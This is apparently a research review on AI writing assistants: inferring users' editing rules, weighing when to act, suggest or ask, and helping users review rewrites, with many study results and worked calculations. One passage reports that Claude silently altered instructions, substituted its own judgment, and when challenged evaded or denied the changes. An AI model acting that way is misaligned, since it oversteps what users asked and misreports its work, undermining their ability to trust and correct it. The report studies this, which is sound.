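*RLDE* (2026) presents a prose editor that can make only certain small kinds of edit and was penalized in training for changing the meaning. The editor's rate of unnecessary edits was 12.4%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-4. It also scored higher than GPT-4 for preserving meaning (4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.5), but slightly lower for overall quality (4.4, compared with 4.6). GPT-4 is a very old model, and the texts came mainly from language learners, so the comparison may not hold for a current model editing a business report.

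Separate replacements don't protect the sentences that the assistant does change. "The lab contaminated the samples" is still an accusation when it arrives as a neat replacement for one sentence. To catch errors like this, the assistant can compare the facts before and after. For the sentence about the pilot, it could list them like this:

| | Original | "The regional office approved the pilot" | "The regional office delayed the pilot twice before approving it" |
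| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approved it | Regional office | Regional office | Regional office |
| Number of delays | Two | Missing | Two |
| Who caused the delays | Not stated | Not stated | Regional office |

The comparison has to check for both added and missing information. A warning about new information, like the ones in the editing tool InkSync, could catch the blame added in the last column but not the delays that were left out.

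The scoring programs in DELEGATE-52 compare documents in much the same way, but each was written for one kind of document. Laban and colleagues used them only to measure damage. A report has no fixed structure that a program could read, so a language model would have to make the lists and might make mistakes. Asking for specific facts should still work better than asking whether two texts mean the same thing, which GPT-5.4 judged poorly.

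Relying on a model to report its own changes to a text would be risky. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 instructions it had silently altered, Claude admitted to substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of cases. In another 20.0%, it avoided the question, denied the change or kept the caveats it had added.

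## When should the assistant act, suggest, ask or do nothing?

Once the assistant has inferred a rule, it can make a change, suggest it, ask the user a question first, or leave the text alone. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to want the change and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How predictable users are

Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested how well language models can guess what a user will ask for next. The 1,136 test cases in his benchmark, EditRecBench, come from real conversations in which ChatGPT produced something, such as code, a document or an e-mail, and the user then asked for a change. Models read the conversation before the request and made five guesses at what it would be. A guess counted only if it covered everything the user asked for.

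| Source of the five guesses | All requests | No new information | New information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model | 47% | 57% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| The same five common requests every time | 17% | 20% | 9% |

"New information" means something the model couldn't have worked out from the conversation. For example, one user asked for a polished e-mail requesting a training session, then wanted to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host it. The edits to the board report contain no new information, so 57% is the more relevant figure. But they changed several things at once, which makes a request harder to guess. GPT-6.1 Sol matched 66% of requests for a single change and 13% of those for three or more.

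These figures give the model five attempts. Its first guess was right only 28% of the time.

Kikuta also trained a small model to judge whether each list of guesses was likely to contain the right one, so that the assistant could show only the promising lists. With a strict filter, 62% of GPT-6.1 Sol's lists contained the right request, but the filter kept only 37% of the hits. For every 1,000 cases, that works out as follows:

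| | Lists shown | With the right request | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 1,000 | 470 | 530 |
| Strict filter | 280 | 174 | 106 |

The filter removes 424 useless lists and 296 useful ones, so it is worth using only if a useless list wastes at least 70% as much of the user's effort as a useful one saves. A row of clickable suggestions is easy to ignore, so a looser filter might be better in a chat window. Kikuta didn't test this with users.

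EditRecBench tests how well models predict the requests people type, not the edits they make by hand. Every test case ends with a request, so the results don't show how often a model would suggest changes to someone who was already satisfied.

### What a mistake costs and what a question costs

To decide what to do with a prediction, the assistant needs a rough estimate of how much each outcome would help or hurt the user. Suppose a change the user wants adds 1 point, an unwanted change subtracts 4 because the user has to find and repair it, a question subtracts 2, and leaving the text alone scores 0. These numbers are invented to show how the decision works.

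Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a particular sentence changed. The expected values are:

- Acting: *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4
- Asking, then changing the sentence only if the user says yes: *p* − 2

Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.8. Asking is never better than doing nothing, because the question subtracts 2 and the answer adds only 1 even when the user is certain to say yes.

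Rule A would change all 18 flawed sentences in the later sections of the report, and rule C would change none of them. Suppose the assistant has narrowed the possibilities to these two rules and gives A a probability of 60%, close to the 57% it gave A after the user rejected a change to a contract quotation.

- Acting: 18 × (5 × 0.6 − 4) = −18
- Leaving them alone: 0
- Asking whether to continue through the whole report: 18 × 0.6 − 2 = 8.8

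Asking is worthwhile here because one answer settles 18 sentences. If the same 60% chance applied to only one sentence, asking would waste time.

Asking beats acting whenever the damage it would prevent, 4 × 18 × (1 − *p*), is greater than the cost of 2. That remains true until *p* passes about 0.97. The range in which a question is worthwhile grows quickly with the number of places it would settle:

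| Places settled by one answer | Leave alone | Ask | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 80% | Never | Above 80% |
| 3 | Below 67% | 67% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 18 | Below 11% | 11% to 97% | Above 97% |

Doubt alone doesn't justify a question. If the assistant had a separate doubt about each of the 18 sentences, it would need 18 questions, and the total would be 10.8 − 36 = −25.2. The assistant also shouldn't ask when the answer would make no difference. For example, it may not know whether the user's rule covers footnotes, but it shouldn't ask if the report has none.

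### Suggestions and undo

A suggestion shows the user a change before it goes into the document. Suppose that reading one costs 0.2 and that the user always judges it correctly. Its value is then *p* − 0.2, because an unwanted change costs only the time it takes to reject. At 60% confidence, the four options compare like this:

| | One sentence | 18 sentences that depend on one doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
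| Act | −1 | −18 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | −1.4 | 8.8 |
| Suggest each change | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Suggestions work best for isolated sentences, and a question works best when one doubt affects many sentences. This assumes that users reject bad suggestions. In the spreadsheet test by Agrawal and colleagues, a simulated user who accepted every suggestion ended up with more work.

Undo reduces the harm from a mistake in a different way. Suppose the assistant changes all 18 sentences and the user can undo all the changes at once, for a loss of 1. The expected value is 0.6 × 18 − 0.4 × 1, or 10.4, which is better than asking.

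But the user has to notice the mistake. If they don't, 18 unwanted changes carry a total penalty of 72. With these numbers, acting with undo beats asking only if the user has at least a 94% chance of noticing. That may be realistic for a new date format, but it is much less likely for small wording changes on page four, especially if the user sends the report to the board without rereading it.

### Choosing questions by their expected value

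The calculation for the 18 sentences is an example of a standard idea in decision theory, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an assistant should ask:

Net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

In the report, the assistant makes 18 wanted changes if the user says yes and none if the user says no, so the expected value after the answer is 10.8. Without asking, the best action is to leave the sentences alone, which is worth 0. After subtracting 2 for asking, the net gain is again 8.8.

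In one method, a language model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each possible question, the model predicts the answers and how each would change those probabilities. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and stops asking when no question has a positive net value.

Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They valued a correct diagnosis ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In one comparison with the same penalty per question, the method kept asking about a patient for several rounds after a system with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

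It did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In a test with Gemini that mixed animals and diagnoses, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An assistant with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model had probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

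Dong and colleagues don't consider what happens if the user can correct the assistant afterward. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add this possibility. Their system, REVOIR, compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps learning from a correction. They tested it on ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. The table gives averages for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with one setting for how many words the user would tolerate:

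| System | Can the user correct it? | Questions | Corrections | Answer score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVOIR | No | 5.2 | None | 0.55 |
| REVOIR | Yes | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Same system, but aiming only to reduce uncertainty | No | 8.2 | None | 0.53 |
| Same system, but aiming only to reduce uncertainty | Yes | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

REVOIR asked less than half as many questions when corrections were possible. The version that aimed only to reduce uncertainty asked many more questions and gave slightly worse answers, since some of what it learned didn't affect the answer.

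A second test used cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that letting reasoning models think longer didn't make them better at deciding when to ask. Above a low level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question it assumed the user meant.

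Real users may be less helpful than these simulated ones. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an assistant had to make plans, such as delivery routes, with a person who knew facts missing from the records. The researchers collected 79 sessions with 19 people. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have fixed it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An assistant that relies on corrections should expect some that only tell it the plan is wrong, not how to fix it.

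Tang and colleagues also tested whether models ask about the right things. They paired facts that sounded equally important, but only one in each pair mattered. In one task, the best plan changed if one vehicle had to be back by 10:00, but not if another had to be back by 10:40. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better at finding the useful ones.

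An assistant editing a report can use SMARTedit's method and check where rules A and C give different results. That is probably more reliable than asking a model to think of a useful question.

### Asking less and asking earlier

A model can also learn to get more information from each question. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from each of a set of photograph descriptions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, saw the shortened description and could ask a simulated user one question for each missing detail. Its reward in training was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description.

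Training raised the share of details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When it could choose when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered less.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph. Participants could stop answering questions whenever they liked.

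| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The final descriptions and images were also closer to the originals with the trained model. People answered fewer questions, but each exchange was much longer, so the number of questions is a poor measure of effort. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, while someone deciding how a report should sound has no such reference and might find long, detailed questions much harder to answer.

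The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave software agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points in the task. In one set of tasks, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time if they learned the missing goal 10% of the way through, 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through, and 39% if they learned it 70% of the way through. The rate was 40% for agents that never learned it.

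When the models could choose whether and when to ask, they asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, but its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three.

Edits to a report are easier to reverse than many of these agents' actions, so asking late would do less damage. It still makes sense to ask about scope as soon as the user hands over the remaining 58 sentences, because the user is already thinking about the task and the assistant hasn't yet rewritten anything it might have to throw away.

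Simply telling a model to ask whenever a request is ambiguous can backfire. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested three instructions with GPT-5.4 and simulated users. An example of an ambiguous question is "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", which could refer to either of two famous footballers. They called a conversation clean if the model made no wrong assumptions and asked no repeated or irrelevant questions. On general-knowledge questions, the results were:

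| Instruction | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Clean conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Detailed advice drawn from earlier mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39% |

Telling the model to ask prevented most wrong assumptions but led to a lot of repetition. Sometimes the model asked for confirmation even when it had already worked out what the user meant. The instruction lowered the share of clean conversations from 36% to 17% for database queries but raised it from 20% to 30% for requests to draw charts, where the model would otherwise guess what to put on each axis.

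The detailed advice did best on all three kinds of task, but even with it, most conversations contained at least one of these errors. Dutta and colleagues developed the advice from conversations on the same benchmarks, so it might help less elsewhere.

### When the estimates are wrong

All of these calculations need a probability, and the ones models give tend to be too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of having agents state their confidence, and all three produced figures consistently higher than the actual success rate. The figures were still useful for ranking, since they tended to be higher when the agents were right.

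An assistant can partly correct for this by comparing its past confidence with what users accepted. Suppose users wanted only 70% of the changes it was 90% confident about. Making one such change would seem to be worth 0.5 but would actually be worth −0.5. One user won't provide enough examples for this comparison, so the developer would have to combine results from many users.

Overconfidence matters less when the assistant has many places to change, because it should then ask across a wide range of confidence levels. With 18 sentences at stake, an assistant that is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure will still ask, because an unnecessary question has a penalty of 2, while 18 unwanted changes have a penalty of 72.

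The right penalty for asking a question is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. People probably mind the fourth interruption more than the first. Suppose a second question would settle whether to change eight more sentences, and the assistant estimates a 30% chance of a yes. With a penalty of 2, asking is worth 8 × 0.3 − 2, or 0.4. If the penalty for a second interruption is 3, asking is worth −0.6 and the assistant should leave those sentences alone.

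Asking users how often they want to be interrupted may not help much. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 choices between situations in which an assistant might offer to draft something. People ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no effect on their choices. The effort the writing would take mattered most. Predictions based on people's stated preferences were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their behavior. Neither is very accurate, but it seems better to learn when to interrupt from the suggestions a user dismisses than from a settings page.

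Users can also be wrong about the document itself. They might say "yes, everywhere" because they forgot that a later section has to follow another department's style. If 10% of answers are wrong, the value of asking about the 18 sentences falls from 8.8 to about 4.8. If more than about 22% are wrong, the assistant would do better to leave the sentences alone.

Asking a question can even make users more likely to accept later mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people on six everyday decisions. People who got clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the assistant's responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including responses that broke a condition the user had stated. They were especially likely to accept errors in the part of the decision the questions had covered.

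The user with the board report might react the same way. After answering a sensible question about the later sections, they may trust the assistant with those sections and not notice where its new sentences change the meaning.

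## How can a user check an inferred rule before it spreads?

Suppose the assistant has settled on rule B, which changes every passive and every wordy phrase in the report. The user wants rule A, which leaves the two contract quotations and the six passives with no actor as they are. Before making B's 29 changes, the assistant could ask the user to confirm any of these:

| What the user confirms | In the report | Mistakes the user can catch | Mistakes the user can't see |
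| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule in words | "Use the active voice and cut wordy phrases" | A wrong aim, such as shortening everything | Missing exceptions, bad rewrites |
| A preview of every change | 29 sentences, before and after | Unwanted changes, meaning drift | Missed places, effects on later documents |
| One passage on which the rules disagree | A contract quotation and its proposed rewrite | B in place of A | Anything that doesn't affect the quotation |
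| A choice among outcomes | Three sample sentences, with four answers about which to change | A wrong rule, if the right one is among the answers | Rules missing from the answers, bad rewrites |

The description in the first row fits A, B and C equally well, so a user could agree with all of it and still end up with a misquoted contract. The user can check the rule's scope only if the description also includes its limits, for example "in every section, including inside quotations".

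The preview contains the eight unwanted changes, but the user has to notice them among 21 good ones. It also omits everything the assistant would leave alone. If the assistant had inferred rule C, the preview would show only three good changes, all in the opening section. The user would see nothing to object to, and 18 flawed sentences would remain uncorrected.

A user can judge a single quotation in seconds, and their answer rules out either A or B. But the user still can't tell from it whether the assistant will leave out the two delays when it rewrites the sentence about the pilot.

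### Finding a passage that separates the rules

In programming by example, a distinguishing input is one for which two programs that fit all the examples give different outputs. The quotation "Payment shall be made by the client prior to delivery" is a distinguishing input for rules A and B, because rule A leaves it unchanged and rule B turns it into "The client shall pay before delivery". The sentence about the pilot isn't one, because both rules would change it in the same way.

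With more than two candidates, some passages separate them better than others. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, score each input by its entropy, which measures how uncertain the system is about the right output:

H = −Σ P(output) × log₂ P(output)

Here P(output) is the total probability of the programs that give that output. If all the programs agree, H is zero. With three equally likely programs, H is 1.6 bits if all three outputs differ and 0.9 bits if two of them match.

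The scores for the report use the original priors (40% for A, 10% for B, 30% for C and 20% for D) and count only whether a rule would change the passage. This assumes that the sentence about the pilot comes in a later section.

| Passage | Would change it | Would leave it alone | Entropy in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed sentence in the opening section | A, B, C, D | None | 0 |
| Sentence about the pilot | A, B, D (70%) | C (30%) | 0.88 |
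| Contract quotation | B, D (30%) | A, C (70%) | 0.88 |
| Sentence that is fine already | D (20%) | A, B, C (80%) | 0.72 |

On average, an answer reduces the uncertainty about the rule by the entropy of the question, so the system should ask about the passage it is least sure how to treat. The uncertainty starts at 1.85 bits, and asking about the quotation lowers it to an average of 0.97 bits. A user who wants rule A will say no to changing the quotation and yes to changing the sentence about the pilot, and only rule A fits both answers.

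The quotation and the pilot tie on entropy, so the assistant needs another way to choose which to ask about first. Le and colleagues score each question by the probability of the most likely rule left after the least helpful answer. For the quotation, the least helpful answer is "change it", which leaves D as the most likely rule, at 20%. For the sentence about the pilot, it is "leave it alone", which leaves C, at 30%. By this measure, the assistant should ask about the pilot first, because either answer leaves a rule at 30% or higher. In 457 simulated spreadsheet tasks, questions chosen this way led to a wrong program only twice, but the system asked at least one unnecessary question in 113 tasks.

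The shortest series of questions is too hard to compute in general, so Tiwari and colleagues choose one question at a time. Even that would be slow with tens of thousands of rows, so they group similar rows and consider only a few from each group.

The groups also help when the candidate programs all make the same mistake. Suppose a user has turned "12 in" into "12", and the column also contains "30 cm". Most of the candidate programs would return "30", so the entropy is low, but the different unit puts the row in a group of its own. Tiwari and colleagues argue that the user should see that row. Similarly, neither of the user's edits touched a quotation, so the assistant could show the user one even if all its candidate rules would treat it alike.

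They tested several versions on 791 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly:

| How the system picked the next row | Unnecessary questions | Times the user had to find an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It waited for the user to find an error | 0 | 4,840 |
| Highest entropy, without grouping | 5,082 | 3 |
| Highest entropy, with rows grouped by their outputs | 276 | 193 |

Grouping removed nearly all the unnecessary questions, but the system stopped too early more often. An unnecessary question requires only a quick confirmation from the user. Stopping early is worse, because someone then has to notice that the program is wrong.

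Every method of this kind can only distinguish between rules on its list. Suppose the user wants a fifth rule, which rewrites "The samples were contaminated" but leaves quotations alone. Rejecting the change to the quotation excludes B, and the assistant might then settle on A without considering the fifth rule.

### Choosing among outcomes

*Choose, Don't Label* presents Socrates, a 2026 tool that replaces separate examples with multiple-choice questions. In its photo-editing example, the user is Alice, the smiling blonde woman whose face stayed clear. She wants to blur everyone but herself. Socrates describes an imaginary photo of Alice, someone who is smiling but not blonde, and someone who is blonde but not smiling. Alice then chooses which faces should stay clear: only hers, hers and the smiling person's, hers and the blonde person's, or none of these options.

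Socrates builds such a question in four steps:

1. For each pair of candidate programs, it works out the conditions under which their results would differ.
2. It picks a simple situation that separates as many pairs as possible.
3. It works out what each program would do in that situation and sorts the programs into at most four groups of similar size.
4. It finds a short description that fits each group's results and no other group's. GPT-4o then puts the situation and the answers into plain words.

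The user's choice eliminates every program outside the chosen group, and Socrates repeats the process until the remaining programs all do the same thing. Whatever the answer, a question eliminates at least this share of the candidates:

1 − (size of the largest group ÷ number of candidates)

For the report, the contract quotation divides the four rules into two pairs, so it guarantees only a half. An imaginary passage can do better. Suppose a later section contained a passive sentence that names who acted, a passive quotation and a clear active sentence. The assistant could ask which of them to change:

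| Answer | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Only the passive sentence | A |
| The passive sentence and the quotation | B |
| None of them | C |
| All three | D |

One answer is now enough to identify the rule, and it eliminates three quarters of the candidates. The report doesn't need to contain such a passage, so the assistant can also ask about cases that will come up only in later documents. It should include "something else" as an option, in case the user wants a rule that isn't among the candidates.

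Socrates solved all 157 test tasks, which involved rearranging tables and nested data, and editing or searching for photos. Earlier methods, in which the user gives the correct output for selected inputs, solved 76% to 78% of the data tasks and 86% of the photo tasks. They usually failed because several programs produced the same outputs on every input available for testing, and the one they picked was wrong on other inputs.

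In these tests, a simulated user always chose the right answer, and the right program was always among the candidates. Socrates also had to calculate what every program would do, which is possible only for programs in a restricted language. For a rule like "sound less defensive", a language model would have to predict the outcomes, and its predictions could be wrong.

Real people made mistakes. The researchers had 18 computer science students answer both kinds of question:

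| Task | Multiple choice, correct | Giving the output, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Photo search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The paper describes the overall difference as 38%, which is a relative improvement equal to 24 percentage points. The students took about the same time either way, except with tables, where choosing an answer was faster than typing out a table.

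Even 88.5% accuracy per question is a problem when a task takes several questions, because one wrong answer permanently eliminates the right program. If a task takes three questions and the mistakes are independent, a user will get all three right about 69% of the time. At 64.1% accuracy, that falls to 26%. An assistant that relies on a question should therefore let the user change the answer when the result looks wrong.

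Clarifying questions also did well in an earlier comparison by Mayer, Soares and colleagues. Le and colleagues report that in this 2015 work, the questions beat both extra examples and English paraphrases of the candidate programs on speed and users' confidence. In their paper, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues treat users' lack of confidence in the inferred program as a major barrier to adoption.

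### Correcting the rule itself

In 2017, *Programming Not Only by Example* proved that some unwanted operations can't be ruled out by any number of examples. If a program outputs a list, adding two steps that each reverse the list leaves the output unchanged for every input. Every example that fits one version therefore fits the other, so the user can't rule out "reverse" by giving more examples. More generally, examples can't rule out an operation if some program equivalent to the right one contains it.

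The researchers therefore let programmers mark parts of a proposed program to remove, keep, or keep at the beginning. They tested this with 32 developers, who could give examples, marks or both, depending on their group. Those who could give both chose marks 66% of the time.

| Feedback allowed | Sessions that ended with a working program |
| --- | --- |
| Examples only | 28 of 33 |
| Marks only | 18 of 27 |
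| Both | 24 of 32 |

The marks were popular but didn't make people more accurate. Each round was faster with marks, but people needed more rounds, and the total time didn't differ significantly. The main weakness of examples was that the resulting programs often worked but contained useless steps. This happened in 18 of the 22 examples-only sessions for two of the three tasks.

A useless clause in a preference description matters more than a useless step in a program. Suppose the assistant infers "active voice, no wordy phrases, dates written as 3 March", and the rest of the report contains no dates. The user can't detect the date clause from a preview of the report, but the assistant will follow it in the next document. A user who sees the description can delete the clause. A user could easily have trimmed the 11 preferences that GPT-4o inferred from one edit to a summary.

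It is less clear that people know which clauses are right. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and the other with 449 people choosing films. A language model listed reasons for various choices and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. The researchers linked each dimension to a direction in the numbers their prediction model used, so a correction in words could change the model's predictions.

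Each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three of the model's inferences in words. One group could accept or remove each inference, and another could adjust it on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The table shows how much this feedback improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen, compared with the same model without the feedback.

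| Feedback | Dilemmas | Films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adjust on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped in three of the four cases. They helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is encouraging for an assistant that has seen only two edits. But people who accepted or removed inferences about films preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, even though it didn't improve the predictions. A user who confirms an inferred rule may just find the description appealing.

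Lai and colleagues found that people misjudge what makes them want writing help, which is another reason for caution. Predictions based on people's stated priorities did slightly worse than predictions that weighted every factor equally. Timing also seems to matter, since participants mentioned urgency, the factor they overrated, in 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing but in 66% of those they gave afterward.

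This finding applies only partly to checking an inferred rule. Lai and colleagues had people rank general factors in imaginary situations, without a draft to look at. A user who sees a contract quotation next to its rewrite can tell that the quotation should stay as it was without explaining their motives. The finding is a stronger argument against questions like "Which matters more to you, brevity or the active voice?" An assistant would do better to offer two versions of a sentence, one short and passive, the other longer and active.

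### Approving many changes

Someone who has confirmed the rule still has to check the rewrites. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, describe InkSync, an editor in which a language model's suggestions appear as separate changes that the user can accept or dismiss. It offers three safeguards against false information:

- Warn: InkSync flags any suggestion that adds information the draft didn't contain.
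- Verify: the user can ask for search queries to check the new information before accepting it.
- Audit: after the editing, a separate view highlights all the text that came from the model, so that the author or someone else can check it again.

To test these safeguards, the researchers had 35 people customize e-mails for an imaginary travel agency. They deliberately made GPT-4 put factual errors into about half its suggestions.

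| | Without warnings | With warnings and verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate suggestions per person | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate suggestions accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Even with the warnings, people accepted more than half of the inaccurate suggestions. After a second round of checking in the audit view, they had prevented or detected 73% of the errors in total. People had only about five minutes per e-mail, and the chat panel had a button to accept all its suggestions at once. Everyone did the task without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

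These figures are old, and a current model would make fewer errors unless instructed to make them. They are still some of the most relevant evidence on how carefully people approve changes to prose. In a survey of 64 professionals for the same paper, 17% said they copied a chatbot's revised version in full.

The user could check a rewrite in the report, such as "The lab contaminated the samples", against the original sentence, but a web search wouldn't help. With little adaptation, the audit view could highlight the changed sentences in the finished report so that a colleague could compare them with the originals before the report goes to the board.

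Reviewing changes one by one becomes tedious, as engineers using RAID found even when its proposals were right. Approving them all at once is quicker, but then nobody reads them. Find and replace in word processors has long had the same problem. Marshall's thesis, *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (2003), points out that confirming each replacement and replacing everything at once can both lead to errors. It develops and tests an alternative that groups similar matches.

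An assistant could group its changes to the report by the kind of sentence and put the groups least like the user's own edits at the top. Both of those edits changed sentences that named who acted, and neither changed a quotation. Under rule B, the groups would be:

| Order | Group | Changes | Wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Quotations | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Passives with no actor | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Active sentences with a wordy phrase | 9 | 9 |
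| 4 | Passives that name who acted | 12 | 12 |

Suppose the user reads ten changes carefully and then approves the rest. They will see all eight unwanted changes if the unusual groups come first, but fewer than three on average if the 29 changes come in random order. The user can also reject a whole group with one click, which teaches the assistant more than rejecting one sentence does.

Grouping takes the changes out of reading order, which makes it harder to judge whether a new sentence fits the one before it. It can also hide a bad rewrite in a group that looks routine. For example, "The regional office approved the pilot", which omits the two delays, would be one of 12 changes in the last group, and a user who approved the group as a whole would miss it. The assistant should therefore move a rewrite to the top if a comparison with the original finds a fact added or missing.

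No published study seems to have tested this kind of grouping on prose that a language model has rewritten. A useful study would show three groups of users the same changes, presented differently to each group: in document order, grouped with the unusual cases first, or behind a single button. The researchers could plant a few unwanted changes and a few cases of meaning drift, then count how many of each the users approved.

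The preview could also include sentences the rule narrowly excluded. If the assistant had inferred rule A, it could list "The samples were contaminated" and the other five passive sentences that name no actor under "left unchanged". A user who wanted them rewritten could then say so without searching the report for them.
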